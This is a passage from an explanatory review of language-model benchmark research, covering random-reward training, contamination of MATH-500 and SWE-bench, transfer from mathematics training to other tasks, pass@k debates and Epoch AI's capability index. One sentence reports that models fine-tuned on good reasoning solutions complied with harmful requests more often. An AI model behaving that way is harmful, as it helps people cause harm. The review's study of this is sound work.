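Grading Qwen's answers at random during training produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct grading. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly failed to improve with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, which was newer than any of the models, training with bad grading changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

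Shao and colleagues think the training amplified a habit the model already had. Qwen often reasons by writing Python code, even when it cannot run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code.

The algorithm can strengthen such a habit because it caps how much one update can raise each token's probability, typically at 20% of its current value. A token at 50% can rise only to 60%, but a token at 85% has a ceiling of 102%, so the cap doesn't limit it. The cap therefore restricts rare behaviour more than common behaviour, even if the rewards are random.

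The switch to code cannot easily explain the whole 21-point gain from random rewards. If answers with code had stayed 60.9% accurate and answers without code 28.0% accurate, using code 90% of the time would have given an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0, or 57.6%, which is a gain of eight points.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on benchmark questions, so they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let it continue. It produced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly without being given the whole question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen reproduced none of the questions in LiveMathBench, a set from May 2025. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included MATH-500 questions.

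The team then generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model on these problems. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

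Part of the gain probably did not come from learning. Alibaba's official chat format lowers the untrained model's score, and without that format the untrained model scored close to what it reached after training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

Wu and colleagues' recall test is more convincing than their training comparison. Calculating a long expression is a different skill from solving a competition problem, and they also used a different reward, with partial credit for near misses. Either difference might explain why random rewards failed on the new problems.

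Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, challenged both explanations. The cap affected fewer than 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen could improve with random rewards even when they removed it. They also obtained gains with a strong version of Llama that had been trained on another model's outputs, and attributed these gains to the model's strength. If most of a model's answers are already right, random rewards go to fewer wrong ones. But the original Llama and the model that produced the training outputs both show contamination on MATH-500, so the gains are weak evidence against memory as the cause.

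Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provided better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its training on newly generated school problems. Random rewards hardly helped the versions from the main phase of training. For one version from early in the next phase, they raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, and four of eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. But the effect was erratic across twelve versions from this phase, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding ten points in only three.

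In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. With the training questions removed, the model could not have been retrieving their answers.

Random rewards can therefore raise a score even when a model hasn't memorised the answers, although memorisation very probably contributed to Qwen's MATH-500 results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, still calls the cause an open question. OLMo-2's large gains appeared just after its developers switched to a mixture with more task-focused data, which may be relevant. Practice on a type of problem could give a model skills that almost any further training brings out, even if the model has never seen the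 test.

### Puzzles that grow

Another way to alter a question is to make it larger. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers, did this with four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers added discs and compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long reasoning. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, which the researchers interpreted as a fundamental limit.

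*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the largest puzzles tested something other than reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. If each move takes ten tokens to write down, the full list needs over 300,000 tokens, more than many models could output. Some of the other puzzles had no solution, but the automatic grader still marked models as failing them.

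Small slips could also account for much of the collapse. The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves. A model that has the correct method and gets each move right with probability 0.999 will produce a list without errors only 36% of the time, and at 0.99 almost never. A score of zero therefore does not show that the model lacks the method. Asking for a program that prints the moves would test that better.

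These objections don't apply to the results for small and medium puzzles, whose solutions were short enough to write out. Those results support the modest claim that long reasoning helped the models of early 2025 mainly on medium-sized problems. The models' unreliability over a thousand steps was also a weakness for anyone who needed the steps carried out. But many textbooks give the method for the Tower of Hanoi, so adding discs tests careful execution much more than the ability to find a method.

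### Software bugs with published fixes

Contamination is harder to avoid in programming, where realistic tests often use real software. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug reports from public projects. For each one, the model has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. The original programmers' fixes are also public. By September 2026 the top score was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code.

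OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original patch, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI also examined tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct patches. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks, which implies that about 82 had faulty tests.

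These figures make the 97% score look suspicious. A system with that score failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 with faulty tests. A patch can pass such a test if it happens to match the original programmer's arbitrary choices. Memory of the original patch would make this much easier, though a good programmer who follows the project's conventions would sometimes match those choices too.

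*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more direct test of memory, similar to the partial questions that Wu and colleagues gave to Qwen. Experts divide a bug report into pieces and reveal them to the model one at a time, from general to specific. The model also sees the task's identification number but none of the code. After each round, the experts check whether the model's output contains task details they have not yet revealed. A model could infer some details from the topic, so the experts require more concrete evidence before they count a detail as recalled.

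Benchmarks that use public code are not always contaminated. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer set of programming tasks, compared models' successful patches with the originals and found no cluster of near-copies. This rules out widespread word-for-word recall, but a model might still remember which file to change or what the bug was.

A model can also find the answer during the test if it has internet access or the test is set up carelessly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks and grades every patch in a clean copy of the software. Leading systems still solve almost all the tasks. The new procedure stops models from looking up the fixes, but the public fixes are older than the models, so the models may have memorised them in training.

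### What new questions leave open

A test can rule out memorised answers only if its questions were written after the model's training ended and do not reuse older ones. GSM1k and the contests in MathArena come close to this for models that predate them. High scores on these tests are good evidence that a model can solve other problems of the same type.

Testing a model on new questions of the same type as a benchmark's cannot show whether the developer trained the model for that type. To make the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues matched the new problems in GSM1k to those in GSM8K so closely that people trying to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. But a model trained on a million imitations of GSM8K would be just as well prepared for GSM1k, and would show no gap between its scores on the two.

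Models' rankings on three mathematics contests, AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, correlate above 0.8 in MathArena's data, so a model's rank on one is a good guide to its rank on the others. All three contests ask short, self-contained questions with a single checkable answer, and reinforcement learning on such questions would prepare a model for future contests as well as past ones.

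## Training experiments on transfer from mathematics to other tasks

The most direct way to find out whether training for one type of problem helps with anything else is to train copies of one base model on different data or by different methods, then test every copy on tasks outside the training set. A base model is a language model that has finished its initial training on text but has had no fine-tuning. As in the harness comparisons, only one thing varies, in this case the training. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models because the experiment requires access to the model's weights.

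### Mathematics training and its side effects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 open models that developers had already tuned for reasoning. They used three groups of tasks: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The main comparison covers nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning and five trained with reinforcement learning. Eight of the nine supervised models improved on other reasoning, but all nine got worse on the tasks that need little reasoning. Four of the five reinforcement learning models improved on those tasks.

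A survey of models cannot isolate the effect of the training method when the models also had different starting points. Seven of the nine supervised models started from versions that already followed instructions well, while all five reinforcement learning models started from untuned base models. Those seven therefore had more instruction-following ability to lose during training.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for each correct final answer. In supervised fine-tuning, one copy of the model learned to imitate correct solutions with long reasoning, and another learned from correct solutions without it. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote both sets of solutions.

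The reinforcement learning copy did best at mathematics and improved on all eight benchmarks in the other two groups. The supervised copy with long reasoning did almost as well at mathematics but got worse at programming and on every non-reasoning test.

### The Transferability Index

To put a number on transfer, Huan and colleagues take each benchmark *b* in a group *g* and divide the trained model's gain by the base model's score. The group's relative gain, ΔR, is the average of these fractions over its *n* benchmarks:

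ΔR(g) = (1/n) × Σ [R(b, model) − R(b, base)] / R(b, base)

The Transferability Index (TI) divides a group's relative gain by the relative gain in mathematics:

TI(other) = ΔR(other) / ΔR(math) × 100

TI(non) = ΔR(non) / ΔR(math) × 100

If a model has improved at mathematics, a positive index means that it also improved on the other group of tasks. The table shows the calculation of the non-reasoning index for the reinforcement learning (RL) copy and the supervised copy with long reasoning (SFT). CoQA consists of questions about a passage, MC-TACO tests common sense about time, IFEval tests instruction following, and HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up facts.

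| Benchmark | Base | RL | Relative change | SFT | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | +328% | 52.0 | +300% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | +309% | 37.0 | +298% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | +45% | 85.0 | +41% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | +21% | 25.0 | −10% |
| **Mathematics, average** | | | **+176%** | | **+157%** |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | +182% | 1.7 | −83% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | +9% | 38.2 | −44% |
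| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | +1% | 42.3 | −39% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | +14% | 2.3 | −94% |
| **Non-reasoning, average** | | | **+52%** | | **−65%** |

Before rounding, the index for reinforcement learning is 0.5162 / 1.7589 × 100, or +29.3. For supervised fine-tuning it is −0.6475 / 1.5705 × 100, or −41.2.

The index is very sensitive to benchmarks on which the base model did badly. CoQA accounts for 88% of the reinforcement learning copy's non-reasoning gain, because the base model scored only 10% on it. Without CoQA, that copy's index falls from +29.3 to +4.6, while the supervised copy's index changes only from −41.2 to −37.4. The harm from supervised training is therefore well established in this experiment, but there is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning helped on these tasks, where it mostly avoided doing damage.

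Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also mislead. The supervised copy without long reasoning has an index of −250.2, six times worse than the other supervised copy's, even though it lost less on the non-reasoning tests (45% on average, against 65%). Its gain in mathematics was so small that dividing by it inflated the loss.

The index for other reasoning has a similar problem. It depends mostly on ACPBench, a multiple-choice planning test on which the base model scored 10.7% and all three trained copies scored between 65% and 70%. If each question has four options, guessing would give 25%, so the base model was probably failing to answer in the expected format. The copy that barely improved at mathematics scored highest. Much of the apparent transfer may be learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format.

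### Why reinforcement learning does less damage

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it only reinforces text that the model would already write. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model to imitate another writer's text word by word, including habits of style unrelated to getting the answer right. Huan and colleagues think supervised fine-tuning overwrites general abilities.

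To test the idea, the researchers measured how much each training method changed the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On IFEval it was 0.019 for the reinforcement learning copy and 0.283 for the supervised copy without long reasoning. In one example, a request for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the response, most of them relevant to the task. The supervised model's response had 158 such changes and was full of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are much more useful for solving a hard mathematics problem than for writing an email.

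The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Huan and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal representations moved. On non-reasoning tasks, the average shift was nearly the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) and supervised training with long reasoning (38.2), yet the copy trained with reinforcement learning improved while the supervised copy lost more than half of its average score.

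### Supervised training with more passes and more data

Later experiments suggest that Huan and colleagues stopped supervised fine-tuning too early, after one and a half passes through the data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the poor transfer with a single pass and then continued to eight. Scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. By the end, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval.

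The problem-solving procedure seems to carry over more than the mathematics does. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. Countdown contains no science, but its solutions include a lot of checking and backtracking. By contrast, training on lower-quality solutions to real mathematics problems cut the LiveCodeBench score to 20.4%. The models trained on good solutions also complied with harmful requests more often.

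A second objection is that these comparisons typically give reinforcement learning more data, because it uses many attempts at each problem while supervised training uses one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected for this with Qwen2.5-7B by increasing the supervised data from 15,000 sample solutions to about 138,000. The supervised model then generalised about as well as the reinforcement learning model, and slightly better with the best mixture of sources.

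But 90% of that best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that supervised training doesn't need reinforcement learning. It fits the idea that imitating text harms a model less when the text is similar to its own. Scores can also depend heavily on answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one of Hou and colleagues' supervised copies scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would give. That copy must have given most of its answers in a form the grader didn't accept, so part of reinforcement learning's large lead on this test may have little to do with reasoning.

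The results also depend on the base model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but many scores on other tasks rose for one model and fell for the other. Supervised training made Gemma worse at every task tested outside mathematics, perhaps because a Qwen model wrote the training solutions, which resembled Gemma's own output less than Qwen's. The claim that reinforcement learning generalises and supervised training memorises fairly describes some common training recipes, but it does not always hold.

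### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics and five other domains. They took 3,000 problems from each domain, trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on each set, and tested every copy on all six domains.

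Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training data came from another domain. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do without running it) and questions about tables improved substantially only with training data from the same domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base models' initial training included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills. This is plausible, particularly as Qwen2.5's training data very probably included some of the mathematics test questions too, but they did not vary the initial training, so it remains a hypothesis.

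*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on any of four domains raised the model's mathematics score, but its logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training on logic and puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025) also found transfer to mathematics, with training on games improving algebra performance by 21.8%.

A rise in a mathematics score is therefore weak evidence about what a developer trained on, and it predicts little about performance on logic tasks. Guru's results include scores on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 1.0% on them. A model of the same size trained on all of Guru, which includes such puzzles, scored 39.4%.

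Training on harder mathematics problems can improve a model's mathematics but weaken its programming. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model mainly on the difficult mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% after training on the full set. However, its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, was 73.1%, compared with 82.3% for the full set. A developer who tested only mathematics would have chosen the difficult problems and missed the lower programming score.

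A copy trained on all six domains at once generally matched or beat the copies trained on a single domain, though it also saw six times as many problems.

### From answering questions to acting

Agent tasks are a harder test of transfer because an agent has to act over many steps with tools it may not know. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments, including an online shop, a simulated household and a crafting game, then tested them in the other four. The 7B model's success rate rose by an average of 41 points in the training environment and by about three points in the others. Training in BabyAI, a grid world, cut the model's score in the online shop from 28.6% to 10.3%.

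Transfer within an environment was excellent. Training only on the shop's easy tasks raised the 7B model from 17.4% to 77.5% on the hard ones. A held-out test from the same environment would have suggested strong generalisation, even though most of the skill did not transfer outside the shop.

Training on mathematics alone has so far done little to improve models' performance as agents. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model which learned to look up its own reference material while solving mathematics problems gained 1.7 points on a web-research benchmark, while models given fixed reference material during the same kind of training scored below the base model. In the other direction, from agent tasks to reasoning, *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) found that imitating successful runs in a simulated household lowered a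 model's GPQA-Diamond score by 6.9 points, and that adding reinforcement learning roughly restored it.

The most encouraging result comes from a larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. Although none of the tasks was software engineering, the model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work on a command line. The share of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts that included a formal test of the code also rose, from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the model looked up the same information less often.

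Checking one's work is useful in both office tasks and coding, so this is a believable route for transfer. But Mehta and colleagues did only one full training run, and they work for Surge AI, which sells training data. They also trained the model on 3,000 successful runs by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, before using reinforcement learning. They did not separate the effects of the two stages, so the model may have picked up the habit of testing by imitating Kimi.

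### Whether reinforcement learning creates new ability

Reinforcement learning may produce these gains by giving a model new abilities, or by making it more reliably use abilities it already had.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. With one attempt, the trained models did better. As *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at *k* = 128.

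An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both (its chance on B is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%), while the trained model still solves only A. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

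Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. In their tests, training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve, so supervised training did better on this measure.

One reply is that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. At least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for five of the six clear cases in AIME 2024. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that lucky guessing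 explains the whole effect.

The result depends on the task and the model. Cheng, Hao and colleagues reproduced the crossover on AIME with a 7B model but not with a 32B one, and on zebra puzzles the trained models stayed ahead. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that mathematics training raised Qwen's pass@1024 on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, from 34% to 51%. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. On combinations of features absent from its training, the model's success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70%, but it still failed almost completely on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

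Training can raise even a model's pass@1024 without giving it a new ability. If a model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, its chance of finding it within 1,024 attempts is about 10%. If training makes the solution ten times as likely on each attempt, that chance rises to about 64%, although the model could already produce the solution before training. Because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, researchers have to choose how likely a solution must be before they count it as one the model could already produce.

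Two studies from October 2026 support the view that most of the gain is in reliability. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the change came from finishing answers within the length limit when it was tight, and from being right more often when there was more room. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write AIME solutions but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

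Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems mostly to bring out what open models can already do, except where it combines existing skills or where the base model almost never succeeds. The gains can still extend beyond mathematics. Yang found that models trained almost entirely on mathematics also became more reliable at physics, by about three points on average, in all 16 cases where the length limit was not the main obstacle. This helps someone who asks a physics question only once, whether or not the ability is new.

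### From open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and a large share used Qwen. Frontier models are much larger, and their training is longer and mostly undisclosed, so the results could understate or overstate transfer in frontier models. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models gained more on outside tasks from training on the same solutions, while weaker ones tended to copy only the solutions' length. If that trend continues, results from small models understate how well large ones transfer. But the same team found that very aggressive training eventually lowered scores on outside tasks and in mathematics, and developers competing for a headline result have a reason to train aggressively.

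Frontier developers also train on many domains at once. The Guru results suggest that this is a good way to build a capable model, but it makes transfer hard for outsiders to detect, as with OpenAI's Olympiad model. Only the developer can train a second copy without the mathematics data and compare the two.

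## Patterns across many benchmarks and models

Outsiders can't retrain a frontier model with its mathematics data removed, but they can compare many released models' scores on dozens of benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, a high score on one helps predict scores on the rest, even for someone who doesn't know how the model was trained.

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in a different category almost as well as in the same category.

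Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks whose results span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged five to fifteen, since both increase with age, but hardly at all among children of the same age. Correlations across years of releases are therefore a weaker guide to differences among this autumn's leading models.

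### One large component and one small one

Researchers use principal component analysis to look for a few dimensions that account for most of the differences in a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The method gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, using the weights that spread the models' totals out as much as possible. These totals are the first component. The method then finds a second set of weights, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component would account for nearly all the differences if one ability determined every score, but no component would account for much if the benchmarks measured unrelated skills. A dimension is called a general factor if it accounts for much of the difference between models across many benchmarks.

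Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes such an analysis of benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The main weights were fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Models that rank high on this component therefore tend to be good at science, programming and mathematics.

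Half of the variation in scores is a lot for one dimension to explain, but the other half could reflect luck, real differences in skill and any fitting to particular tests. The figure also depends on guesswork, because many of the models had not been run on many of the tests. Epoch AI filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. This method assumes some of the regularity that the analysis is meant to detect, and it may have made the first component look larger.

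The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised that the pattern described Claude. The five highest-ranking models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

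### Whether the general factor is deep or contingent

Benchmark results look much the same whether models have one general ability or many separate ones. Epoch AI calls the first possibility the "deep" world, where a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together there because customers want all the abilities, so developers work on all of them.

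Skill at one task has carried over to other tasks in some AI systems but not in others. Deep Blue could only play chess and AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas early language models learned only to predict text and still beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, as they would need such data less if one ability determined performance on everything. But it isn't decisive, because training on that data might also improve other skills. The training experiments on open models don't fit either world neatly, since training on mathematics helped in some fields but not others.

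Whether the factor is deep matters most for a new model trained towards one test. Suppose that, among 30 existing models, every ten extra points on a mathematics test have gone with eight extra points on a legal test, because each generation had more training in both subjects. Now a developer adds only mathematics problems and gains 20 points on the mathematics test. If the old pattern held, the legal score would rise by 16 points. That might happen if the factor is deep, but if it is contingent the gain could be zero, because the developer hasn't added the legal training that helped produce the pattern. Results from the 30 earlier models can't show which would happen, since nobody trained any of them on extra mathematics alone.

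Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, so they cannot tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which creates a selection problem.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a more practical use of the general factor. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Models take different tests, and some tests are much harder than others, so a plain average would not work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

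The index borrows from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. It relates a model's score on a benchmark to three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer estimates all three numbers at once from the whole table of scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

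Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 units above the difficulty of both ARC-AGI and WeirdML. Its predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 0.72 on ARC-AGI and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 0.59 on WeirdML.

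Ho and colleagues found that one number per model fits the data well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81% of the variation on average, but they had fitted it to those same scores, so this doesn't show how well it would predict new ones. They also compared their estimates with the "time horizons" of METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. For this comparison, they held back about 40% of the models for validation. The combined estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A combination of tests is evidently a better guide than a typical single test, though the models span several years, which makes any such match look stronger.

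### When a score is far above its predicted value

Once the formula predicts a score for each benchmark, a reader can look for results far above the prediction, but raw percentage gaps are not comparable between benchmarks. Suppose the model with an ECI of 150 scores 90% on ARC-AGI instead of the expected 72%. According to the formula, a typical model would need an ECI of about 156 to do that. It would need an ECI of about 173 to score 90% on WeirdML, so that result would be far more surprising.

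A large gap might mean that the developer fitted the model to that test, or it might be luck. Epoch AI's formula for the standard deviation of scores around the expected score *μ* is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ depends on how noisy the benchmark is. If σ is 0.1 and the expected score is 72%, the standard deviation is about nine points, so a score of 90% is two standard deviations above the expected score. A model tested on all 41 benchmarks would get about one result this far above its prediction by luck alone, and the developer would probably put that result in the headline.

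Other outliers reflect a real strength. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different kinds of work. Claude's strength would be useful to a programmer choosing a model, and it doesn't imply that Anthropic fitted the model to one benchmark.

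A model's scores on related benchmarks can help explain a high score on one. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to recalculate a model's capability from its mathematics or programming scores alone. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. If a model does unusually well on one mathematics benchmark but its other mathematics scores are ordinary, a plausible explanation is that it was fitted to that benchmark. If all its mathematics scores are high, it is either good at mathematics or prepared for mathematics tests in general, and the index doesn't show which.

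Differences in testing can produce an outlier too. Many of the scores in Epoch AI's data come from outside sources that did not run every model with the same harness, and changing the harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by about 36 points. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only their best scores, so it adds its own tests and independent leaderboards. A weakness elsewhere can also produce an outlier. If a model is poor with images, its ECI falls, and its ordinary scores on written questions then look too high.

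A model can also have been trained for a benchmark without its score being an outlier. If every developer trains for the same popular benchmark, all the scores on it rise, the formula treats the benchmark as easier, and no model stands out. A developer who prepares a model for most of the 41 benchmarks raises the model's ECI itself. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* says the index measures a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which may be a distorted reflection of capability. That description seems fair, but preparing for 41 varied benchmarks is much more work than preparing for one, and a model that does well on all of them has at least a wide range of skills.

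### Low scores and changes of rank

A model's scores often fall sharply from one test to the next. This can happen simply because the second test is harder, so the drop is not by itself evidence of narrow training. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a set of practice problems for the AIME contest and 19% on FrontierMath. That gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model for contests, because FrontierMath is much harder and other models score low on it too. GPT-5 nano, a slightly weaker model by ECI, scores 8%.

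Comparing a model with others helps show whether difficulty alone explains its lower score on a harder test. Suppose models A and B score 90% and 80% on an old test, then 30% and 20% on a harder one. Both drop by 60 points and their order is unchanged, so difficulty explains the results. If A instead scores 10% on the harder test while B still scores 20%, difficulty alone can't explain why A now ranks below B, so something about A suits the old test or doesn't suit the new one.

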